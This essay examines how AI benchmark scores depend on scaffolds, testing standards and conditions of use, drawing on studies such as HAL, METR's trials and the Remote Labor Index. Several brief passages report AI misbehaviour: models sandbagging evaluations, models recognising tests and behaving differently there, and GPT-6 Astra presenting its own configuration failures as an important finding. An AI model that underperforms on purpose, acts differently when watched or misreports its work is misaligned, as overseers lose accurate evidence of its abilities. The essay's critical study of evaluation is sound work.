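1. The scaffold builds a prompt from its instructions, the task, the list of tools and as much of the earlier work as fits.
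2. It reads the model's reply to find a tool command or a final answer.
3. It runs the tool and adds the result to the record, perhaps in shortened form.
4. If something fails, it may try again or show the model an error message.
5. It starts the next step or stops.

Suppose a model has 50 steps to fix an error in a program with 2,000 files. With a search tool, it may find the right file in one step, but without one it has to open files one at a time and may run out of steps. If the scaffold deletes old results to save space, the model may open the same file twice. If the scaffold runs the program's tests before accepting an answer, the model gets a chance to correct its mistakes. The same model could therefore pass with one scaffold and fail with another.

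An agent can perform better with fewer tools. Zhang and colleagues cite a case in which the software company Vercel cut an agent's tools from 15 to two, and the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%.

A scaffold can even do the work that the benchmark is supposed to test. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable source. The scaffold repeated failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Two leading models both scored 97.5, and a simple script without a language model scored 96.8. The scoring also gave invented records as much credit as correct ones. When the team left retries, duplicate removal and submission to the models and compared their records with the correct ones, scores ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two older models.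 Neither change alone would have revealed these differences.

### One model under two scaffolds

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) runs the same models with different scaffolds, which makes such effects easier to see. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, report 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. On some benchmarks they compared a specialized scaffold with a general-purpose one. HAL's page for *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a random selection of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, shows how large the gaps can be:

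| Model | SWE-Agent (specialized) | General-purpose scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 34% |
| o4-mini, low effort | 54% | 6% |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 46% | 12% |

Sonnet solved 34 tasks with SWE-Agent and 17 with the general-purpose scaffold. Each result comes from a single run, but the gap of 34 percentage points is more than three and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap may be partly due to the amount of work done, since the SWE-Agent run cost $506 and the other cost $128. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper per solved task, at about $7.50 compared with $15.

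In CORE-Bench Hard, agents must reproduce the results of published research from its code. HAL lists Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) at 42.2% with CORE-Agent, a scaffold made for this benchmark, and 33.3% with a general-purpose one. About a week after HAL published its results, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the team that the model did much better with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. HAL lists that score as 77.8%. Correcting some grading errors by hand raised it to 95.5%, and the team announced that *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

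The older Claude Opus 4.1 had the opposite result, scoring 51.1% with CORE-Agent and 42.2% with Claude Code. Anyone who saw only the CORE-Agent scores would have thought the newer model was worse at this work.

Some scaffolds contain errors. Kapoor and colleagues found that one for τ-bench included real test tasks among its worked examples, so they discarded its results. On three other benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in about 40% of the tasks they failed. Giving a model more time to think failed to improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

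### Separating the model from the scaffold

Suppose two models each take a test with two scaffolds:

| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 70% | 65% |
| Model B | 50% | 76% | 63% |
| Average | 55% | 73% | 64% |

The models' averages lie 1 point above and below the overall average of 64, and the scaffolds' averages lie 9 points above and below it. If these two effects simply added up, A would score 64 + 1 − 9 = 56 with X. It actually scores 60. The remaining 4 points are the interaction, which measures how much better or worse a model does with a particular scaffold than the two separate effects predict. It is 4 points up or down in every cell. The variance of the four scores is the sum of the three squared effects:

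total variance = model + scaffold + interaction = 1² + 9² + 4² = 98.

The ranking reverses because the interaction is larger than the model effect. A leads by 2 × (1 + 4) = 10 points with X, but trails by 6 points with Y, since 2 × (1 − 4) = −6. The scaffold accounts for 83% of the variance and the model for 1%, but the scaffold effect alone would not change the order. If Y had raised both models by 18 points, A would still be ahead. The scaffold effect misleads people when they compare scores from different scaffolds. Someone who reads that A scored 70% and B scored 50%, without knowing that A had the better scaffold, will think that A is 20 points better.

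### Can scaffolds matter more than models?

Zhang and colleagues argue that they often do, at least on tasks with many steps and among leading models of similar ability. These limits matter because a scaffold does little when a model answers a single question, and no scaffold will make a very weak model as good as a very strong one.

One experiment tested this idea by running three models with three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. The minimal scaffold had no retries or checks. The improved one shortened the history and retried failed tool calls, and the full one also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state.

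| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Separating the variance as before gives 16.7 for the scaffold, 1.8 for the interaction and 0.6 for the model. Zhang and colleagues include the interaction on both sides of their ratio, and report that changing the scaffold produced 7.8 times as much variance as changing the model. They also count six of nine possible reversals in the order of two models.

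The gain from better scaffolds is convincing, since all three models improved by at least 8.5 points, but the reversals are not convincing. In the repeated SWE-bench runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent's score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks, which corresponds to about 3.4 points on 100 tasks, or 2.4 for an average of two runs. Errors of this size could produce all the differences between the models in the table, and therefore all six reversals.

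The ratio of 7.8 also depends on what the researchers compared. They picked models that were close together on a leaderboard, which reduced the variance between models, and included a deliberately bare scaffold, which increased the variance between scaffolds. They don't claim that the ratio applies elsewhere.

Their other evidence comes from published scores. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with the benchmark's standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, a difference of 9.5 points. Six leading models differed by only 4.9 points with the standard scaffold. These figures come from a leaderboard page by Morph, which sells tools for coding agents. On the same page, Morph reports that its own search tool raises scores by about two points and changes the order of two models. Morph also notes that the standard leaderboard for the benchmark's private tasks now mixes two scaffolds.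 In another example, Grok 4 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified with SWE-Agent and 72% to 75% with a scaffold from its own developer, xAI. Both companies benefit from large gains, so the figures may show unusually favourable cases.

More independent evidence points the same way. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified made a difference of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. The effect can shrink as a test becomes saturated, however. In September 2026, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the top three models scored between 96.2% and 97.0% with one standard scaffold, so a better one could add at most a few points. (Some of those passes may reflect memory, given the flawed tasks that OpenAI found.)

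### Where scaffolds agree on the ranking

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed almost 30,000 attempts from HAL's nine benchmarks to see whether different scaffolds rank models in the same order. With enough tasks, their measure of agreement is approximately

model variance / (model variance + interaction variance).

The scaffold's own variance is left out because its effect raises or lowers every model's score equally. For models A and B, the result would be 1 / (1 + 16), or about 0.06, so the ranking with X would barely help predict the ranking with Y. Among the real benchmarks, agreement ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, where agents use websites, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard.

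These estimates are rough, since each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval runs from almost zero to 0.58 for Online-Mind2Web and from 0.63 to 0.95 for CORE-Bench Hard. Still, the estimates fit what Kapoor and colleagues saw on Online-Mind2Web, where Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI models with the other. Even when agreement is high, the order of two models can reverse, as it did for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard.

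Across all nine benchmarks combined, neither models nor scaffolds were clearly the larger source of variance. This gives Zhang and colleagues' thesis some support, because HAL's models differ much more in ability than the three in their study, which should make the model matter more. But it doesn't support a general rule that scaffolds matter more. Which matters more depends on the benchmark and on the models and scaffolds being compared.

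Adding tasks would hardly help to rank the models themselves. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of any of these rankings by no more than about 0.10, and on Online-Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153. A scaffold that suits one model gives it an advantage on the new tasks too, so testing with more scaffolds would help more.

### Which thing should the score describe?

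The same benchmarks were much better at ranking complete systems, meaning a particular model with a particular scaffold, with reliabilities that Hardy and colleagues estimate at between 0.94 and 0.99. Differences between scaffolds therefore count as error only when the goal is to measure the model on its own.

To find out which of two models is better, a researcher has to test both with the same scaffold, tools and budget, and preferably repeat the comparison with other scaffolds. These conditions also have to stay the same over time. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, so the difference between scores from before and after the upgrade isn't all due to better models. The set of tasks can also vary. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 tasks, while OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on 477 because of technical problems with the rest.

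A government that wants to know whether a model could help someone attack a power grid needs to measure the model's best performance. Its testers should try several scaffolds and allow a generous budget, as a determined attacker would. Their best score is still only evidence of a lower bound on the model's ability, because someone may later find a better scaffold. Opus 4.5's 42.2% on CORE-Bench Hard was a correct score for the model with CORE-Agent, but a bad estimate of the model's limits. Testers who try many scaffolds should choose among them using different tasks from those in the final test, or the winning score will be partly luck. Comparing two models at their best is harder still, since the one whose scaffold received more engineering work has an advantage.

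Software buyers should test the product with the settings their employees will use. On MBABench 2.0, where agents build financial models in spreadsheets, Snorkel AI lists GPT-6 Astra at 15.8% in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and at 7.9% in ChatGPT. Claude Fable 5.1 also scored 7.9%, in Claude Code. The gap between the two Astra scores is only eight of 101 tasks and may be partly chance, but 7.9% is still the relevant score for an accountant who has ChatGPT and not Codex.

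## Attempts at common standards, and the case against them

If every tester used the same prompts, scaffold and budget, a buyer could compare scores from different sources without first investigating how each tester worked. A more limited standard can still be useful. Testers could agree on vocabulary, on procedure, or only on what they have to disclose. A report published by NIST lists all three among the AI standards that are urgently needed.

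Testers don't even define terms like "hallucination rate" the same way. In its report AI 800-3, NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, how well a model does on the exact items in a test, from generalized accuracy, how well it would do on all similar items. Suppose a model that answers each item the same way every time scores 80% on 500 items. Its benchmark accuracy is 80% with no random error, but its generalized accuracy is 80% give or take 3.5 points. Two testers could therefore correctly report different margins of error for the same result.

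### Why speed was easier to standardize

MLPerf, which the industry consortium MLCommons runs, shows that competing companies can agree on a procedure. For its training tests, the organizers choose a task, a dataset and a quality target, and each company measures how long its hardware takes to train a model to that target. In one task used for years, the model had to correctly label 75.9% of a set of ImageNet pictures. Training time varies randomly between runs, so companies average several. In the "closed" division everyone trains essentially the same model, while the "open" division allows other designs.

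The target stops companies from gaining speed by training badly. Suppose chip X processes twice as many pictures per second as chip Y, but its arithmetic is so coarse that the model needs three times as many pictures to reach 75.9%. Y then finishes in two thirds of the time X takes, although X would rank first on pictures per second.

The target is itself a benchmark score and may be a poor measure of how well the model recognizes pictures in general. That hardly matters here, because the score only determines when timing stops, and the result is in minutes. But when the aim is to measure ability itself, holding time or money constant doesn't help, because the result is still a score whose meaning depends on the choice of items. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word "benchmark" to surveying, where it meant a physical mark from which people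 measured heights. Tests of ability have no such mark. METR's time horizon comes closest, since it is in hours of human work, but it can change by hours when METR removes a few tasks.

### Where official work stands

In January 2026 the US government's testing centre at NIST released AI 800-2, a draft voluntary guide to automated benchmarks. It covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results, and includes a glossary. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The comment period closed in March, but other governments' testers were still citing the January draft in July.

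NIST has since taken two approaches. In July it announced a programme that will grade models on data their developers haven't seen (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The programme will begin with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Like the speech recognition tests of the 1980s, it will use one procedure for everybody. In August NIST published a draft, AI 200-2, with a four-stage method for organizations to build their own evaluations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this method with "one-size-fits-all tests". A common test suits users who want to compare models, while a custom one suits a hospital deciding whether to buy a particular model.

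The newest draft, from 24 November, concerns uplift, or how much a system improves people's ability to do something. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until 22 February. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, a term that the centre has also added to its own name.)

ISO and IEC work together on formal international standards for AI. In 2022 they published a standard vocabulary for AI and a specification for measuring how well a program sorts things into classes. Neither explains how to test a general-purpose model. NIST tries to speed up standards work by writing "zero drafts", which standards bodies can take up and change. One covers how to document models and datasets. The other covers testing, and NIST says it is meant to fit with current and future ISO/IEC standards. In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards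 to support the EU's AI Act, mainly for high-risk uses such as hiring.

Government AI institutes also work together directly through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which dates from November 2024 and includes nine countries and the European Union. In July 2026 the network published its first joint guide, *Best Practice* (2026). Under the guide, evaluators should record, among other things, the model version, the company hosting the model, the version of the test code and all settings, and keep full logs of the model's answers and any AI judge's marking.

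The guide also advises testers to tune their prompts on 70% to 80% of the items and use the rest only for the final score. This prevents the selection bias that comes from publishing the best of many attempts, but it makes the score less precise. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so about 50 would be left for the final test. A score of 80% on 50 questions has a margin of error of 11 points either way, compared with under 6 for the whole set. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and adds that the absolute number of items usually matters more.

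Joint tests of actual models are narrower. In July 2026 the British and American institutes assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with other models on a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It shows 95% confidence intervals.

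In August the White House said it had finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it didn't release the document or the metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). If the metrics are secret, outsiders can't tell what it means for a model to pass, though secrecy may be sensible for test questions about weapons.

### What Article 55 requires

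The AI Act goes furthest on paper. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations carries this risk. The duty has applied since August 2025, but there still seems to be no official European standard that sets out such a protocol.

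Until there is a common standard, developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the code requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result is not caused by faults in the test), external validity (the result carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility (someone else can repeat the evaluation). Two companies can meet these requirements with different tests, scaffolds and budgets, so their scores may not be comparable.

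This is less of a failure than it sounds, because Article 55 is meant to find dangers in each model, and testers need the prompts and tools that bring out that model's full capabilities. Ranking models would require uniform conditions, but the law doesn't require a ranking. The wording still contains a tension, because agreeing on a protocol takes time, and by then it may no longer reflect the state of the art.

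### Shared software, shared records and audit trails

Voluntary projects have had more influence on daily practice. Inspect, a free program from the UK's AI Security Institute, handles the routine parts of a test, such as querying the model, dealing with errors and keeping logs. Two testers who use the same Inspect test with the same settings avoid accidental discrepancies like LLaMA-65B's conflicting MMLU scores. But anyone can change the default settings, so two testers using Inspect may still run different tests.

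EvalEval, a research coalition hosted by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and the research group EleutherAI, works on disclosure. One of its projects, *Every Eval Ever* (2026), is a common file format and public collection for results that are otherwise scattered across papers, blog posts and leaderboards. Another, *Evaluation Cards*, combines such results with information about the models and benchmarks. It shows that 78% of the collected results leave out at least one detail of the setup needed to repeat the test. The most common omissions are the limit on output length and the settings for how the model chooses each word, both of which can change a score. Some of these details may be published in places the collection doesn't cover, so the 78% figure may overstate how much goes unpublished.

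Another proposal is to report a benchmark's faults alongside its scores. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues for "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Every published score would come with the results of any manual review, the unstated requirements in the tests, the checks for leaks and, where part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, a second score for that part.

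SWE-bench Pro is an example of what this would add. OpenAI's audit found many broken tasks, but according to Ganhotra the company didn't publish which ones. With that list, anyone who had a model's results could calculate its score on the sound tasks alone. Companies evidently know about some of these problems. Ganhotra points out that in its GPT-5.5 announcement, OpenAI marked the model's score on the benchmark with a note about evidence of memorization. The announcement also included a score of 73.1% on an internal programming test, up from 68.5% for the previous model, without explaining what the test contains.

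An audit trail can also make a benchmark worse. If it lists the function names that hidden tests require, later models may learn them in training and pass tasks they would otherwise have failed. The auditor could avoid this by naming the broken tasks without publishing the missing requirements, so that others can still leave those tasks out.

### The case for a common procedure

In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) calls for public, standardized testing tools because the ability to check AI systems isn't growing as fast as their capabilities. Taylor set up the US government's testing centre and now runs an AI company. The general argument for such tools rests on several premises, some stronger than others.

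People do act on scores from different testers. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. Eriksson and colleagues describe how the AI Act relies on benchmarks in several places, including in deciding which models count as having systemic risk.

Another well-supported premise is that these scores differ for reasons unrelated to the models. Changing only the scaffold has moved a model's score by more than 40 points.

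The argument also depends on the assumption that a common procedure would remove such differences. Such a procedure would remove most of them, but only if it fixed every setting that affects a score, including the program that runs the model.

The weakest premise is that score differences remaining after standardization would reflect differences in ability. Standardization makes a measurement more reliable without making it valid. Suppose everyone in 2023 had adopted the MMLU program that compared complete answers. Testers everywhere would have agreed that Falcon-40B was better than LLaMA-65B, although the two other methods showed the opposite, and there would have been no conflicting scores to prompt an investigation.

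### Targets, unsuitable protocols and delay

A standard test readily becomes a target, and Goodhart's law applies with more force when contracts or legal duties depend on the result. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes what companies already do for publicity. It quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks. It also says that OpenAI paid for the creation of the FrontierMath benchmark, that the partnership stayed secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model, and that only a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the problems.

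Branford and Kraft go too far in concluding that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation", because they don't show that OpenAI trained on the problems. The damage was that readers of the o3 score didn't know they had a reason to ask whether it had.

Regulation can also give companies a reason to prefer low scores, if high scores bring legal duties. Eriksson and colleagues mention research showing that developers can make a model underperform on tests, which is known as sandbagging. Using new, secret questions prevents memorization, but it doesn't prevent sandbagging.

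Another objection is that a single protocol favours the models it happens to suit. On Online-Mind2Web, Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI's with another, so making either scaffold the standard would have given one company's models an advantage. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore distinguishes between how a model produces its answers and how testers score them. Scoring should always be the same, but prompts and settings should be the same only if that serves the purpose of the test, because a prompt that works badly with a model reveals little about what the model can do. This seems right, but it means that a model can gain an advantage when its testers spend more time on its prompts. Limiting that effort, for example by allowing the same number of trial runs for each model, would help.

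Standards also lag behind the models. A formal ISO standard typically takes about three years to develop, while OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro for only five months before withdrawing its support. Private testers can move faster. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, MATH-500 and the full Humanity's Last Exam as "legacy" tests. The Joint Research Centre's *AI benchmarking* (2025), from the European Commission's research service, warns that slow frameworks can delay the discovery of risks.

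Delay is a strong argument against writing particular tests into a standard, but a weak one against standardizing definitions or statistics. The formula for a standard error, for example, doesn't go out of date when a new model comes out. For procedures, the argument's strength is somewhere in between. The network's guide leaves most questions about agents to other documents, although the choice of procedure matters most for agents.

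### Who decides what counts

Whoever writes a standard test also decides which abilities matter. Branford and Kraft argue that popular benchmarks have already become unofficial standards, and that they reward the well-funded labs that can compete for first place. Labs that win get trust, citations and customers, and others then focus their research on the same tests. The paper draws on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who described how ordinary practices can disadvantage a group even when nobody intends it. One of its examples is an analysis of 20 question-answering datasets, several of which had too many questions about men and Western places, so a model gets little credit on them for knowing more about the rest of the world.

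Parts of the paper go beyond its evidence. It calls many benchmarks "largely useless", citing the review by Bean and colleagues in which a little under half of the papers offered no evidence of validity, but a benchmark without such evidence may still be valid. For their review, Eriksson and colleagues started from well-known critical papers and followed the references to find about 100 publications mainly about problems with benchmarks. This is a good way to collect objections, but it can't show how common the problems are.

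The concern about power is still justified, and it applies to official standards too. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists helping to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards" among the centre's tasks. China isn't among the ten members of the network of government institutes.

But without an official standard, the choice falls to the companies and universities whose tests become popular. When NIST publishes a draft, a Kenyan researcher can at least object before it becomes final. Researchers had no such opportunity before MMLU, with its questions about American law and morals, became a worldwide measure of knowledge.

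### Fixing disclosure and leaving the procedure free

A middle position is to let testers choose their methods but require them to disclose what they did. Most of the objections are then much weaker, because a list of settings is hard to turn into a target, doesn't favour any model's scaffold, and goes out of date slowly. Disclosure has also worked in practice, as when Hugging Face explained LLaMA's conflicting MMLU scores by comparing the code of all three test programs.

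However, disclosure doesn't make scores comparable. If two companies use different scaffolds and publish every setting, readers know that the scaffolds may explain the gap between their scores, but not which model is better. To find out, someone has to run both models under the same conditions, which can be expensive. Outsiders can't do this with an internal test whose questions are secret.

Developers could make disclosure more useful by adapting MLPerf's two divisions. They would report one score under a common protocol and another under the best conditions they can find, with the settings for both. Claude Opus 4.5 already has two such scores on SWE-bench Pro, one with the standard scaffold and a higher one with Claude Code. The common protocol would need an expiry date, so that testers have to defend or replace it before it stops suiting newer models.

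## How scores mislead about what a model can do

Even when every tester follows the same protocol, a buyer may learn little from the score about how a model will do at work. The last of the five premises, that the conditions of use resemble those of the test, is often false. A test normally supplies a full description of each task and every file the model needs, and a program checks the result. In an office, the instructions may leave out something everyone there knows, and the person who receives the work may care about things that no program checks.

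### Performance and ability

Performance is what a system does on a particular occasion. Ability is what it could do across a range of conditions, including ones that nobody has tried. The two also come apart in people, since a tired speaker may garble a sentence without having forgotten any grammar, and a student may recite a proof without understanding it. Someone who infers a model's ability from its performance can make two kinds of mistake:

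| | The model has the ability | The model lacks the ability |
|---|---|---|
| It passes the test | Correct inference | Overrated, for example because it remembered the answer |
| It fails the test | Underrated, for example because it ran out of tokens | Correct inference |

A single success can show that a model is able to do a task, provided the tester has ruled out leaks and luck. A failure shows much less, because another prompt or a larger budget might have led to success. But one success is only weak evidence that the model will do the task whenever someone asks, and a single failure refutes that claim.

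The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so their behaviour in a test is a weaker guide to how they behave elsewhere.

### Why an exam says more about a person

A driving theory exam doesn't test whether candidates can recognize a bus, because almost everyone who can answer the questions can do that too. A language model with no camera could get full marks, so we can't infer from its score that it has the same ability.

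Exam scores are informative about people partly because people who have the skills an exam tests tend to have other skills it doesn't test. Suppose 95% of law graduates who pass the US bar exam would also notice if a client left something important out of a story. A law firm could then count on graduates who passed to have this skill. But the 95% figure describes people who grew up among other people and spent three years at law school. Someone would have to measure the rate separately for models that pass the exam.

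A disputed claim about GPT-4 shows how easily a comparison with people can mislead. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that the model had scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam. Eric Martínez objected in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024) that this percentile fits only the February exam, which many people take because they failed in July. Martínez estimated where the same score would fall in other groups:

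| Comparison group | Percentile, whole exam | Percentile, essays |
|---|---|---|
| July candidates | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

The last row is the most relevant for comparing GPT-4 with qualified lawyers, and the essays are probably the part of the exam most like a lawyer's work. But even a correct percentile only ranks the model on the exam, and doesn't show whether the model has the other skills a lawyer with the same score would have.

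Exams can also lead people to underrate models. Someone who can't count the mugs in a photograph probably can't do graduate physics either, so a failure on an easy question says a lot about a person. It says much less about a model. Bengio and colleagues call AI capabilities "jagged" because leading systems answer expert-level science questions but struggle with some seemingly simpler tasks, such as counting objects in an image. (That example, from February 2026, may already be out of date, since the top models in Kelly and colleagues' test got at least 96% on simple tasks of this sort.)

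### Does AI make programmers faster?

Benchmark scores can mislead about how much time AI saves programmers. In early 2025, the best models could solve roughly half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified by themselves. *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* (2026) describes a randomized trial by METR in which 16 experienced developers did 246 real tasks on open-source projects, with each task randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer (METR, 2026).

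The developers worked on their own projects, which they knew well. Someone with that knowledge may spend more time explaining the project to an assistant that has no information about it, and correcting its work, than the assistant saves. The same assistant might help a newcomer, so the result doesn't apply to programmers in general.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the 47 new developers (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out AI having no effect on task time.

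METR thinks the true time savings are probably larger, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

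Suppose a developer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for 40 of them but makes no difference to the rest. Across all 100 tasks, AI would save 20% of the total time. If the developer leaves 30 of those 40 tasks out of the trial, only ten of the remaining 70 benefit, and the measured saving is about 7%.

A reanalysis of METR's data fits this explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a 6% speedup overall, but 12% for tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The tasks they held back were presumably more like these.

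The first trial had the same problem to some extent. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The 19% slowdown may therefore overstate how much AI slowed the developers' work overall. Timing was also unreliable in the second trial, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was busy and couldn't say how long a task had taken. METR considers its new data very weak evidence of how much the benefit of AI has grown.

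### Code that passes the tests but isn't good enough

Programmers propose changes to open-source software by submitting "pull requests", and each project's maintainers decide whether to merge them into the main version. SWE-bench uses automatic tests instead of the maintainers' judgment. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models. Most of these pull requests had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one.

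The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions, which the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently disagree with one another or change their minds over time. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still about 24 percentage points lower than their scores on the automatic tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI solutions that pass those tests.

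METR's figures imply that the maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the passing AI solutions, compared with 68% of the human ones. But the 68% is based on only 47 solutions, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR's intervals don't include. With it included, the adjusted share of passing solutions that maintainers would reject could be anywhere from about 30% to a little over 50%. Even at 30%, reading a score of 60% as "solves 60% of real problems" would be a large overestimate.

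Some of the rejected solutions didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, faults that the tests can't detect. The models had only one attempt, while a human programmer usually gets comments and revises the work. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code, and thinks that better prompts could solve many of the remaining problems.

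### Paid projects and office work

*Remote Labor Index* (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests agents on paid projects that freelancers had already completed. The 240 projects come from the website Upwork and include architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, half of them took a person at least 11.5 hours. Three people compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

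At first, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or six. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate was 15.8%, or 38 projects, less than eight months later. The increase is much larger than chance would explain. The leading model, Claude Fable 5, was well ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%.

The agents also had better conditions in the later round. The spending limit rose from $30 per project to $50, or to $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. Agents had up to 24 hours, and a second agent criticized their work before they handed it in. Without results for the older models under these conditions, we can't tell how much of the increase came from the models.

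The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human graders with an AI judge. The researchers adjusted it until it accepted about as much of four older models' work as people did, which was 3.3%. On newer models, it was far too generous:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

One project asked for pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive image from an image generator, but its 3D model of the room was crude. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI judges are still bad at operating 3D software. The AI judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it is more useful for comparing them than for estimating how much work they can do.

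The agents did no worse on the projects that had taken people longer, so METR's time horizon doesn't describe this kind of work well. An agent may finish digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but fail to transcribe a short piece of music.

The results could still overstate how well models would do in a real job. For example, the index leaves out projects that require talking to the client. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the index to go along with real usefulness. But they point out that its tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so a high score wouldn't show that AI could do a whole job.

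Two results for GPT-6 Astra show how large the gap between test scores and performance at work can be. The model scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. GPT-6 Astra tied for first with Claude Fable 5.1. Both met an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI applies to its employees, but Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a human's work of that quality would have been rejected or sent back every time.

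Astra's worst mistakes were errors of judgment. In a small experiment, it set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A person who made this mistake might still have met most of the criteria for tidy code and correct charts, so the share of criteria met doesn't show how much of the work's value was delivered.

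Hong and colleagues removed the task of making a basic chart from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that task. Models will keep failing a test that drops each task once they master it, even as they take over more of the work.

The gaps may also be getting harder to describe. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Claude Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. It still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but simple errors and made-up facts are no longer the main reason.

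### How people underrate models

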